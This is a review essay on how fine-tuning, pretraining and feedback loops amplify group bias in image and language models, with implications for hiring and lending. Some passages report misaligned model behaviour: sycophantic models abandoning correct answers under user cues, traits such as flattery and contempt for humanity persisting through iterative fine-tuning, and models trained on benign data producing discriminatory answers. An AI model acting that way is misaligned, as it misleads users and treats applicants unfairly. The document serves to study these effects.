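
### When the group is easier to detect than the merit

Choosing the most likely answer does not explain why a model would use group membership when better evidence is available. Hall and colleagues tested whether this happens because the group is often easier to recognise. They needed groups unrelated to the task, so they created artificial ones. They randomly split the categories in each of three standard collections of small images into "positive" and "negative", and trained models to tell the two apart. They inverted some of the images by swapping light and dark. Inverted images formed one group and ordinary images the other.

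The researchers set the bias precisely by choosing which images to invert. At a setting of ε, they inverted ½ − ε of the positive images and ½ + ε of the negative ones. With ε at 0.3, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. Inversion was then a useful but unreliable clue to whether an image was positive. It was also very easy to spot. A network trained to detect it was right 100% of the time on one collection and 96% on another.

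The models did not amplify bias when the training set had none, or when the bias was already complete and could not grow. They consistently amplified it at every level in between. Amplification generally increased with the bias in the data until that bias was nearly complete, but it peaked earlier on the harder image collection.

Hall and colleagues then varied the model's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern it can learn, by changing the number of layers (from 8 to 110), the width of the layers, and the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights small. Each time, amplification was high for the weakest models, lowest for some in the middle, and higher again for the most powerful. They suggest that a weak model has to rely on whatever is easiest to detect, which here was the inversion. A powerful model can detect both the object and the inversion, and uses the inversion to make its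 predictions more confident. The penalty that minimised amplification was nearly three times as strong as the one that gave the best accuracy, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may accept some avoidable bias.

Surprisingly, amplification first rose and then fell as the researchers increased the training data from a tenth of the full set. They suggest that a model with very little data memorises accidental details of its few examples and never learns the bias well enough to exaggerate it. Plenty of data lets a model learn the task properly.

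Amplification was strongest early in training. The models quickly became accurate on images that fitted the bias but took much longer on those that did not. To test whether ease of detection was the cause, the researchers swapped the roles, so that the models had to detect inversion and the object in the picture defined the group. The models then reduced the bias early in training instead of amplifying it. In a final experiment, the researchers blended two pictures, one showing the group and the other the answer, and varied which was more visible. The models reduced the bias when the group picture was faint and amplified it only when the group picture was more visible than the answer.

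This is the most useful result for hiring and lending, because a model can easily read a first name or a postcode but has difficulty inferring from an application whether someone can do a job or repay a loan. If the finding carries over, amplification is likely in decisions about people.

### Scarce data and weak clues

A small dataset can also skew predictions even when its labels are balanced. Leino and colleagues generated artificial data with two equally common outcomes. Each outcome had one strong clue pointing to it, and many weak clues all pointed to the same outcome. They then trained logistic regression, a simple classifier, on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples.

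The classifier gave the weak clues more weight than they deserved. Each error was small, but they all favoured the same outcome, so together they skewed the predictions towards it. The skew grew with the number of weak clues and shrank with more training data. An ideal classifier would have shown no skew, so this kind of bias, unlike the kind caused by uncertainty, can be removed without losing accuracy. Removing weak clues did this in a network that labelled photographs of celebrities "attractive" or not, eliminating 95% of the bias in its predictions.

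A résumé contains many such clues, including turns of phrase, hobbies and the layout of dates. If most of the clues associated with past rejections are also more common in one group, overweighting them would count against that group. Some forms of fine-tuning resemble the experiment. A developer may freeze a pretrained network and train only a new output layer, which is a linear classifier with hundreds or thousands of features, on perhaps a few hundred examples. Leino and colleagues analyse deep networks in this way, as a feature extractor followed by a linear classifier.

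### Unequal errors from balanced data

Collecting equal numbers of examples from each group may not be enough to prevent unequal results. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, trained a separate model on each of two groups and measured the difference in accuracy. They then trained one model on both groups and counted it as amplification if the difference was larger.

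In one test, the easy task was telling flowers from aquatic mammals, and the hard task was telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Both groups had the same number of images. The shared model eventually learned all its training images, but on new images it stayed less accurate for the hard group, and the gap was larger than the gap between the separate models. Bell and Sagun found the same effect between racial groups when a model guessed people's ages from photographs, and between richer and poorer households when a model identified objects in their homes. Different types of model found different tasks hard, so inspecting the data alone would not have revealed the problem.

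Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, provide a mathematical account. Their main result is a formula that predicts the average error for each group when a single model learns from both. It takes in the sizes of the groups, how noisy their labels are, how much their features vary, how many features and examples there are, and how many weights the model has. They also apply it to separate models, one for each group, and compare the gaps:

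amplification = (error gap with one shared model) / (error gap with separate models)

If the separate models' errors differ by 2 points and the shared model's by 3, amplification is 1.5. The theory predicts values above 1 even when the groups are the same size and no feature is misleadingly associated with either. When features relate differently to the outcome in each group, fitting one model to both can increase one group's error more than the other's. Models with more weights than training examples generally amplified the gap, and smaller ones generally reduced it. Amplification was worst in a large model with about as many features as examples.

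The same theory predicts cases where shared training helps. Subramonian and colleagues trained a network on images of red and green digits after making 5% of the red labels and 25% of the green labels wrong. A model trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red, but the shared model did about equally well on both, because it could learn from the cleaner red labels. A lender with unreliable records for one group might benefit from shared training in the same way.

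This definition of amplification compares errors rather than selection rates, and its baseline is a pair of models that most organisations never train, rather than the data or the starting model. The mathematics covers only linear models with features that follow bell curves, and Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that some mechanisms may differ in the non-linear networks used in practice.

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) analyse training on groups of unequal size and illustrate their theory with tabular and image data. They show that standard training can easily settle on a "stereotypical" predictor, which fits the majority and neglects features that matter only for the minority. This predictor is close to the one that fits everybody, but getting from one to the other requires a minimum amount of extra training time. A developer who watches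 only overall accuracy might see little reason to continue training.

### How closely fine-tuning resembles these experiments

Several conditions that increased amplification are common in fine-tuning. A language model with billions of weights has far more weights than an employer has past applications, so it counts as a high-capacity model. Developers often train on a fine-tuning dataset for only a few passes, and Hall and colleagues found the most amplification early in training. The skew in real records is usually partial, which is when their models amplified it.

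The most important difference from fine-tuning is that Hall and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, for 500 passes over the data. A pretrained model already represents much of an application's content, so it may detect relevant experience almost as easily as a name. By Hall and colleagues' account, that should reduce amplification or even reverse it.

The finding on small datasets is harder to apply to fine-tuning. The study attributes the low amplification to the models' inability to learn the bias from so few examples. A pretrained model can learn a pattern from fewer examples, so an employer should not expect a small dataset to protect applicants. It is also unclear where adapters fall on the v-shaped curve, because they add few trainable weights to a very large model.

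The studies also disagree about short training. Subramonian and colleagues show theoretically that stopping early brings their ratio close to 1, the value that indicates no amplification. Both results could hold for the same model, because Subramonian and colleagues measured gaps in error while Hall and colleagues measured gaps in decisions. Neither result supports a general rule about when to stop training.

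### Retraining on a model's own output

Amplification in a single round of training may be small, but it can build up if an organisation uses one model's decisions as labels for the next. An employer would do this by fine-tuning each year on the shortlists that the previous year's model produced.

Taori and Hashimoto studied this process, which they call data feedback. They begin with a model trained on human labels. In each round, they add m new examples with human labels and k examples labelled by the current model, then retrain on everything collected so far. Suppose the bias of a newly trained model never differs from the bias of its training data by more than δ, and that this error does not grow as the dataset does. They prove that, however many rounds follow,

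total amplification ≤ [(m + k) / m] × δ

If each model adds at most 2 points of bias and people supply half of the new labels, the total added bias cannot exceed 4 points. If people supply only a fifth, the limit is 10 points, and if they supply none, there is no limit. The bias therefore stays limited only if each model roughly reproduces the bias in its data and people keep supplying some of the labels. The proof assumes that the mix of new cases stays the same, which may not hold in lending if repeated refusals discourage one group from applying.

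Their experiments show how strongly amplification depends on δ. In an image task where half the pictures showed dogs, the first model almost matched that share. After 90 rounds with 80% of new labels coming from the model, the share of dogs in its predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Taori and Hashimoto then used the same photographs of activities as Zhao and colleagues, selecting activities in which women were over-represented. Women made up 70% of the people in the labels, but the first model predicted 90%. An initial error of 20 points is too large for the formula to give a useful limit. After 16 rounds, the models predicted women 97% of the time when 80% of new labels came from the model, and 95% when half did. In activities where men were over-represented, the share of men in the predictions rose.

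They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to complete sentences, starting from the pretrained weights in every round. The bias they tracked was a tendency to fill text with quotation marks. When each model sampled its completions, the average number of quotation marks rose from 0.4 to 0.6 in 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely completion, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Toxic language stayed at 14.5% of completions with sampling and fell to 11.5% with the search, although 23% of the original text was toxic. Choosing the most likely answer can therefore reduce a rare trait as well as increase a common one.

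Two studies from 2026 extend this work to newer language models, with differing results. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a model with half a billion weights on 27,752 professional biographies, with equal numbers from 28 occupations. In each of five rounds, the model then wrote new biographies and was trained on them. After each round, the researchers tested how well it identified the occupations of men and women in real biographies. They summarised the equal-opportunity gaps across occupations in one score, where higher is worse. In one version of the experiment, the model continued the opening words of real biographies. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

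| Training completed | Continuing real openings | Writing from three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real biographies only | 13.18 | 13.18 |
| Round 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 |
| Round 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 |
| Round 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 |
| Round 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 |
| Round 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 |

The gap rose after one round in both versions, while the model's general abilities had barely declined. In line with existing stereotypes, the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors. Proskurina and colleagues describe this as an early warning that appears before the model visibly deteriorates. In the second version, the gap later returned almost to where it began, but this was hardly an improvement, because by then the model's accuracy on occupations had fallen from 80% to 72% and it scored no better than guessing on a standard test of general knowledge.

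Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found much less amplification. They gave models a trait, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then repeatedly trained a new copy on the previous model's output. With ordinary fine-tuning, the trait usually persisted at the same strength or faded. When they trained on free-form documents, it grew in only 12 of 270 runs, and modest changes to the amount of data could eliminate the growth. When a trait grew, the models' writing often became incoherent.

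The exception was training on preferences between pairs of answers. The traits reliably grew when each round continued from the previous model and favoured that model's own answers, but mostly did not when each round restarted from the original model. This suggests that an organisation that updates a model regularly could take the simple precaution of starting from the same original model each time.

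Roe and colleagues did not test bias between groups, and they counted a trait as amplified only if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100. A hiring gap that widened by 10 points would fall below a comparable threshold but still matter a great deal. They also sampled their models' outputs, which by Taori and Hashimoto's reasoning should keep a bias fairly stable. An employer that feeds yes-or-no decisions back into training runs a greater risk of amplifying bias.

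### Changing what training minimises

If minimising the average error causes amplification, training for a different goal should reduce it. Gandhi and colleagues tested this on four small BERT-type language models, which fill in missing words and which many developers fine-tune for classification. Their method, RobustDebias, is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the error in whichever group is doing worst rather than the average error.

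The researchers fine-tuned the models on template sentences about people, with the word for the person hidden. RobustDebias uses a small additional network to sort the sentences into six clusters, giving extra weight to topics with few examples. It then trains on the largest errors within the clusters, so that good results on many easy sentences do not hide failures on a few hard ones. The method does not need a list of stereotyped words.

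One of their tests, StereoSet, measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype. A score of 50% means no preference. The first two columns of results are for a dataset about gender, race and religion. The last two are for a larger dataset that also covered age, disability and body type, and in which gender, race and religion made up a minority of the sentences.

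| Model | Ordinary, 3 topics | RobustDebias, 3 topics | Ordinary, 6 topics | RobustDebias, 6 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.2% | 52.3% | 63.9% | 56.5% |
| RoBERTa | 65.1% | 54.9% | 66.1% | 54.9% |
| DistilBERT | 59.2% | 53.8% | 65.7% | 54.0% |
| ALBERT | 62.4% | 55.9% | 70.2% | 56.2% |

RobustDebias brought every model closer to 50% and left the models' ability to choose sensible words about the same. On a word-association test, where 0 means no bias, BERT's gender bias fell from 0.62 to 0.25. However, RoBERTa's racial bias in the three-topic dataset stayed at 0.14.

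These are large improvements over ordinary fine-tuning, but they do not establish that ordinary fine-tuning had amplified bias, because Gandhi and colleagues compare fine-tuned models only with one another, not with the same models before fine-tuning. Their explanation for the worse scores with six topics is also open to doubt. They attribute those scores to gender, race and religion being in the minority, but ALBERT scored almost as badly (69.9%) on another six-topic dataset in which these three were the majority.

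This method also groups sentences by topic rather than by the people they describe. Sentences about women and men both belong to "gender", so better performance on the worst topic does not guarantee equal treatment of the sexes. All three tests are intrinsic, and none involves a decision about an applicant. An employer could apply the same principle more directly by training a model on past applications and minimising the error for whichever protected group has the highest error, although this would not correct prejudiced labels.

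### Evidence from outside image classification

Most of the evidence for this view comes from image classifiers and small models, but organisations now fine-tune large language models. Hall and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that they studied only yes-or-no image tasks and that language models need separate work.

The objection is weaker against the likeliest-answer mechanism, which follows from arithmetic and applies to any model that must choose under uncertainty. A larger model can reduce the uncertainty by making better use of each application, but it cannot eliminate it, because whether someone repays a loan also depends on later events, such as illness or redundancy, that no application contains. Some of the image evidence also comes from fine-tuning. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues took a network pretrained on images and fine-tuned it to label objects,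 and average amplification was 3.6 points.

Some evidence also comes from text. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) examines automated marking of answers by English learners and native speakers, and argues that a shortage of learners' answers in the training data leads to bias amplification. It distinguishes between marking weak answers too high, which raises a group's rate of high marks, and marking good answers too low, which reduces it. If a model marks more of the learners' good answers too low and more of the native speakers' weak answers too high, the gap between the groups' rates grows, even if the model's overall error rate is low.

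Proskurina and colleagues also compare their fine-tuned model with the starting model, which most of this research does not do. The equal-opportunity score was 10.32 before any training on biographies. It rose to 13.18 after training on human-written biographies, when the model had not yet been trained on its own output. Fine-tuning on ordinary text therefore amplified bias relative to the starting model. However, this is one result from a very small model, whose accuracy also fell from 83% to 80%.

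None of these experiments fine-tuned a large language model on real hiring or loan decisions and compared its decisions with the labels. Most of the image networks began with random weights or with general training on objects, so researchers could reasonably attribute what the networks learned about groups to the biased dataset. A large language model has already been trained on enormous quantities of text about men, women, races and religions before an employer fine-tunes it. If its decisions are more unequal than the employer's records, the excess may come from that earlier training.

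## The view that the pretrained model decides the bias

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named the "bias transfer hypothesis", the idea that the stereotypes a model learns in pretraining survive fine-tuning and cause harm in the task that follows. A weaker version is that the pretrained model determines most of the harm.

If the hypothesis is right, an employer gains little by cleaning up its records, and the bias has to be fixed mainly by the few companies that pretrain large models. If it is wrong, even a perfectly fair pretrained model offers no protection against biased records.

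### How a bias can outlast fine-tuning

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the mechanism with a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and adds up the results. Each training example changes the weights by

Δw = η(y − p)x

where x is the list of the example's features, y is its label (1 or 0), p is the probability the model gave to a label of 1, and η is a small constant that sets the speed of learning. If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes.

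Suppose a pretrained model gives "foreign degree" a weight of −2, and everyone in an employer's records has a domestic degree. Fine-tuning on those records leaves the weight at −2, however fair they are, and the weight counts against the first applicant with a foreign degree. The same is true of any combination of features that the examples do not cover, and a dataset with fewer examples than features always leaves some combinations uncovered. In a deep network, training can also change the features, so the argument shows only how a bias could persist.

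Salman and colleagues added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a standard pretraining collection. They pretrained image networks on the altered collection, then fine-tuned them on other collections that had no squares. A yellow square on a test image still caused more errors in these networks than in networks pretrained on clean photographs. The effect was stronger when the researchers fine-tuned only the last layer than when they fine-tuned the whole network. With the whole network fine-tuned, most of the other network designs they tried were less affected by the planted bias than their main one.

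The researchers also found that a social bias persisted after fine-tuning. They pretrained a model to tell old faces from young ones, using 4,000 young women but only 1,000 young men, and 4,000 old men but only 1,000 old women. They then fine-tuned it on women alone, half of them young and half old. The model still tended to classify men as old, whether they retrained only the last layer or the whole network. Adding equal numbers of young and old men to the fine-tuning set did not remove the bias when they retrained only the last layer.

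Some biases transferred without anyone planting them. Models pretrained on ImageNet associate yellow circles with its tennis ball category. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on images of animals and vehicles, then placed yellow circles on the test images. Its predictions shifted heavily towards certain categories, while those of a model trained from scratch on the same images did not.

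One of their results limits the hypothesis. When they scattered yellow squares at random across the fine-tuning images, so that the squares no longer indicated anything, fine-tuning the whole model removed the planted bias, but fine-tuning only the last layer did not. A bias therefore survived most easily when the new data contained no counterexamples or when most of the weights were frozen.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

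Each pretrained model is usually fine-tuned on its own dataset, which makes the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning hard to separate. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated them by fine-tuning two language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own instruction dataset and the other's, with three random seeds for each of the four combinations. Models that share a fine-tuning dataset should show similar biases if that data determines bias, while models that share a pretrained model should show similar biases if pretraining does.

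The researchers scored each model on 32 biases. Most are cognitive, such as anchoring, and only a few concern the treatment of people, such as stereotyping and favouring one's own group. In the anchoring test, the model chooses how much of a budget to allocate, once with no hint and once after a question that mentions an arbitrary figure, such as 74%. The score compares the two answers on a scale from −1 to 1.

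Each model's 32 scores form a list, and the researchers measured the distances between the lists. They summarised how well a grouping fits with the silhouette score, which for each model is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other models in its group and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score of 1 means perfectly separate groups, and 0 means no separation.

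| Models grouped | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |

Grouping by pretrained model fits better and was the only one of the three groupings to pass a significance test. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. However, a score of 0.104 is low. Models with different pretraining were only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining, so much of the variation had other causes. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, either of which could contribute to the effect that Itzhak and colleagues attribute to pretraining. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike, and versions of them that other developers had fully fine-tuned showed the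 same pattern.

The pretrained models did not necessarily show these biases before fine-tuning. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, T5 scored −0.03 before its original fine-tuning and 0.50 after it. OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most versions of each model still leaned in the same direction as before. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining had created a hidden tendency, which fine-tuning brought out. If they are right, a lender cannot assume that its records caused a gap just because the pretrained model showed none.

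Another explanation is that instruction data itself creates some biases. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines how often a misleading cue, such as a user's stated opinion, causes a model to abandon a correct answer. In one family of models, the rate rose from 5.3% before fine-tuning on example answers to 57.7% afterward. A model may respond less to what a user wants before fine-tuning, so the result fits either explanation.

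### Tracking stereotypes through training

The newest evidence, on social bias, comes from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested more than 780 saved copies of language models from different points in training. The study used StereoSet and a similar test, CrowS-Pairs, to measure how often each model preferred stereotyped sentences. In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, this preference rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was learning basic language skills. It then changed little through the rest of pretraining and post-training.

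The stereotypes appear to come from how often words occur together in the pretraining text. Yahia and colleagues counted these co-occurrences and found that the models preferred a stereotype more strongly when its words were more strongly associated in the text. This relationship was absent at the start of training but appeared quickly.

The researchers also scrambled the word for the group in a sentence, which disrupted the stereotype, and then restored the model's internal activity at one point to see how much of the preference returned. In the post-trained model, activity copied from the pretrained model restored the preference almost as well as the post-trained model's own activity did, and the reverse was also true. This suggests that post-training left the mechanism behind the stereotype largely intact. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion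 about Olmo 3, in which the location of the neurons linked to bias barely changed over eight stages of post-training.

The strength of particular stereotypes did change. After post-training, the preference for stereotypes about professions was 14.1% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9.7% stronger in Qwen2.5, but 8.9% weaker in Llama 3.2.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but their results suggest that this would be difficult. The effects were inconsistent across models pretrained on 25 different mixtures of text. Removing text from Reddit, for example, reduced gender bias on both of their tests, but raised racial bias on one and lowered it on the other. The stability they found was also under general post-training, and fine-tuning on thousands of hiring decisions influences how a model treats applicants much more directly. Both of their tests are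 intrinsic, so they do not measure such decisions.

### The reply that fine-tuning data dominates

Steed and colleagues did measure decisions, and found that the fine-tuning data mattered more than the pretrained model. They used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on two tasks. The first was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. They compared how often the model recognised the occupations of people originally described as "he" and as "she". The second was to decide whether comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic, using just under 130,000 labelled comments. For this task, they measured how often the model flagged harmless comments as toxic when they mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

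They then altered the pretrained model before fine-tuning it, by adding random noise to its weights, applying a method that removes stereotyped associations, or replacing all its weights with random ones, which erased the pretraining. These changes greatly altered the model's intrinsic bias but had little effect on its bias after fine-tuning. However much debiasing they applied, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". Even without any pretraining, the pattern of bias across occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern.

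In a regression analysis of the two possible sources, the fine-tuning data accounted for almost all the disparity in the biography task. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the recognition rate for "she" biographies relative to "he" biographies was 6.5% higher. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as the debiasing method did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in this relative rate. Pretraining mattered more in the toxicity task than in the biography task. A 10% rise in the toxic mentions of an identity term went with 6.3% more false alarms, and a large rise in the pretrained model's negative associations with the term went with 3.7% more.

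These results show that biased fine-tuning data can produce the disparity by itself. They do not show that pretraining is harmless, because both sources may contain the same stereotype, and removing it from one leaves it in the other. Steed and colleagues found support for this in another experiment, in which they deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data. The original pattern of bias disappeared without pretraining (a correlation of 0.09) but survived almost unchanged with it (0.93). The pretrained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic, presumably because of how people had used the word in the pretraining text. This matches Salman and colleagues' linear argument, in which fine-tuning cannot correct the weight of a feature absent from the fine-tuning data.

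Equalising the number of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation did not help either. Steed and colleagues suggest that the model could still learn from the wording of the biographies, which had not changed. An employer that balances its records by sex may therefore still train a model to penalise phrases that women use more often.

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023), Wang and Russakovsky pretrained an image model to tell men from women. They then fine-tuned it to recognise 11 other traits, using 1,024 photographs for each, and compared it with models pretrained on less gendered tasks. The model pretrained on gender was more biased than the others on four traits, but not on the other seven. Inherited bias was more likely when a trait was strongly associated with one gender or was harder to see than gender. It also shrank as the fine-tuning set grew. For earrings,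 the choice of pretrained model stopped affecting bias at around 512 photographs, but for bags under the eyes it took about 4,096.

They then reduced the bias by changing the mix of photographs. Initially, women made up 20% of the people labelled as having bags under their eyes, in a dataset with equal numbers of men and women. The resulting model wrongly gave the label to men more often than to women, with a false-positive rate 46 percentage points higher. Raising the women's share to 30% cut the difference to 27 points with no loss of accuracy. At 40%, the difference was 5 points, although accuracy fell slightly (from 0.88 to 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). An organisation that cannot collect new examples can instead give more weight to the ones it has, but this left a difference of 17 points at the 40% setting.

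A similar change helped when pretraining had left a group out. A model pretrained mostly on photographs from richer countries recognised household objects from around the world with only 8.4% accuracy when 10% of its 128 fine-tuning photographs came from a geographically diverse collection. Raising that share to 20% increased its accuracy to 21.7%, compared with 13.1% for a more diversely pretrained model fine-tuned with the original 10%.

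The models in this work from 2022 and 2023 were tiny by today's standards, so its estimates of the size of the effect are now mainly of historical interest. The work still shows that the two camps' findings are compatible. Salman and colleagues found that full training on suitable counterexamples could remove a planted bias, and Wang and Russakovsky, who trained every layer, relied on the same effect.

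### Removing stereotypes before fine-tuning

The most direct way to test the hypothesis is to reduce a pretrained model's stereotypes, fine-tune it to make decisions, and see whether those decisions are fairer. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2021) reported early signs that they can be. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and with credit, employment and income data.

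They began with questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", to which the model could answer "women" or "men". They trained it to minimise

L = −λ₁L(unlearn) + λ₂L(learn) + λ₃L(gap) + λ₄L(norm)

The first term makes the stereotyped answer less likely, and the second makes the opposite answer more likely. The third, the squared difference between the two probabilities, pushes them towards equality. The last penalises changes to the model's answers on neutral questions. The λs weight the terms.

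The third term is the main innovation. An older method without it lowered the Gemma model's probability of a stereotyped answer from 81% to zero, which replaced one bias with its opposite. The new method lowered Gemma's probability to 45%, Llama's from 78% to 53%, and Phi's from 71% to 49%.

Arzaghi and colleagues then used LoRA to fine-tune both the original and the balanced models on three datasets. The models predicted whether a person was employed, earned more than $50,000 a year or was a good credit risk. The table gives the gaps between men and women in percentage points, before and after balancing.

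| Task and model | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, Llama | 5.1 → 4.5 | 27.5 → 26.5 |
| Employment, Gemma | 4.7 → 3.9 | 25.8 → 24.4 |
| Employment, Phi | 7.5 → 7.3 | 31.8 → 28.8 |
| Income, Llama | 30.8 → 30.3 | 30.0 → 28.0 |
| Income, Gemma | 31.3 → 30.3 | 31.5 → 28.0 |
| Income, Phi | 34.2 → 33.1 | 39.9 → 36.2 |
| Credit, Llama | 5.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 24.0 |
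| Credit, Gemma | 10.7 → 7.8 | 22.1 → 16.7 |
| Credit, Phi | 13.8 → 7.0 | 21.4 → 10.9 |

Balancing reduced 16 of these 18 gaps. The other two, both for Llama on credit, roughly doubled. Balancing also failed to reduce the accuracy gap between men and women in two of nine cases, making four failures in 27 comparisons.

The improvements were statistically significant for demographic parity and equalized odds, but the test counted only how many results improved, so a fall of 0.2 points counted as much as one of 6.8. Eight of the nine results improved for each metric. If balancing had no effect and each result were equally likely to improve or worsen, the probability of at least eight improving would be 10/512, or about 2%. The test also assumes that the nine results are independent, although the three models shared the same three datasets.

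The size of the improvements supports the view that the fine-tuning data matters more. On the questions about money, balancing removed 85–93% of the difference in probability between the stereotyped answer and its opposite. On the income task, it removed only 2–3% of the demographic parity gap and 7–11% of the equalized odds gap. Most of the disparity on the income task must therefore have come from something other than the stereotypes the questions measured, and the fine-tuning data is the obvious candidate.

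The changes on credit were larger but less reliable. The dataset has only 1,000 applicants, 700 of them good risks, so approving everybody would be right 70% of the time, more often than any model in the table. Arzaghi and colleagues say that their experiments do not establish a direct relationship between intrinsic bias and fairness in decisions.

They also tried correcting both sources at once. In a separate test, they kept the language model frozen and trained a simple classifier on its output, adding a copy of every training example with the person's gender switched. For Llama on employment, the demographic parity gap was 8.4 points with neither correction, 7.1 with balancing alone, 8.0 with the extra examples alone, and 1.4 with both. The other two models showed a similar pattern. This would be expected if bias in either the model or the data were enough to maintain the gap. However,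 combining the corrections did not have this effect on employment when the researchers fine-tuned the language model itself, or on income whether the model was frozen or fine-tuned.

### What the two camps disagree about

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a bias to persist. Suppose a model's gaps in three occupations are 20, 10 and 4 points before fine-tuning and 10, 5 and 2 after it. The two sets are perfectly correlated, although every gap has halved. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in real models when it measured how much a pronoun affected which of two occupations a model chose. The biases of the pretrained Mistral model and its instruction-tuned version had a correlation of 0.99, but the average gap fell from 40.9% to 34.1%. Adding 100 examples that contradicted stereotypes to Llama's prompt, concentrated on its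 most biased occupations, reduced its average gap from 27.8% to 15.1%, yet the correlation with the model's original biases was still 0.91. Such correlations are good evidence that pretraining determines which groups a model disfavours, but they don't measure the size of the gaps, which affects the applicants a model rejects.

The camps have also studied different kinds of fine-tuning. Itzhak et al. and Yahia et al. looked mainly at general instruction data, which has few examples that bear directly on the biases they tested. Steed et al., like Wang and Russakovsky, trained models on thousands of labels for the decision they tested. As one would expect, pretraining mattered more in the first case and the labels mattered more in the second. An employer that fine-tunes a model on its own decisions is closer to the second case.

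Even a large dataset can have very few labels for a particular group. A bank with a million loan records may have only 30 from recent refugees, so its model may have to rely on associations from pretraining when it assesses them. The gap between the model's decisions for men and women could then come from the bank's records, while its treatment of refugees comes from pretraining.

The training method probably matters too, but the evidence is incomplete. Salman and colleagues showed that freezing most of a network preserves bias from pretraining. LoRA also freezes the original weights, but it adds trainable ones throughout the network, so it can change far more than the last layer. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern with adapters and with full fine-tuning, which suggests that adapters do not explain why their results point to pretraining as the source of bias. None of these studies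 compared adapters with full fine-tuning on the same hiring or lending records.

A model that gives fair results after fine-tuning may still hold its old associations. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) found that language models treated mortgage applicants with different racially associated names equally, yet still held information about race that could change the decisions if someone reactivated it. A lender that later fine-tunes such a model should test it for bias again.

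An organisation can test whether the pretrained model or its own records contribute more to the bias by borrowing Itzhak and colleagues' design. It would fine-tune two pretrained models separately on its original records and on a corrected version. Suppose a lender does this and finds approval gaps of 14 and 12 points with the original records, and 6 and 5 with the corrected ones. Correcting the records narrows the gap by 7 or 8 points, while changing the model moves it by only 1 or 2, so the lender should focus on correcting the records. If the gaps were instead 14 and 5 with the original records, and 13 and 4 with the corrected ones, it should choose the second model.

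## The view that harmless-looking data can create bias

According to the views described so far, an auditor can look for bias in skewed labels or in the pretrained model's associations. Supporters of a third view think this is not enough, because a model may start to treat people unfairly after fine-tuning on examples that contain no prejudice. An employer could read every line of its dataset, find nothing objectionable, and still end up with a model that recommends hiring by age or sex.

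Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They use "context confusion" to mean that a model learns a behaviour from examples in which it is acceptable, then repeats it in contexts where it is not.

### From breeding animals to choosing people

Farmers routinely select animals by sex, and people don't generally call it discrimination. Bakman and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write 1,000 training questions and answers about situations like this, and 1,000 test questions about equality between men and women. One training question asks how a breeding coordinator should decide which candidates to match, defer or remove when the records mention sex, kinship and seasonal readiness. The corresponding test question is about a mentorship coordinator who wants to ensure that records of gender,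 kinship and seasonal availability do not lead to discrimination.

The researchers fine-tuned four open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on the breeding examples. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored each answer to the test questions from 0 to 100 for coherence and for misalignment, which here means conflict with human values such as equal treatment. An answer counted as misaligned if its misalignment score was 70 or more. The researchers had also used a model judge to remove misaligned training examples, generally fewer than 1%.

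The table shows the share of misaligned answers to the gender questions. The last two columns are for models trained on two other datasets from the same study, one about keeping and sharing research data and one describing risky or violent acts, such as boxing.

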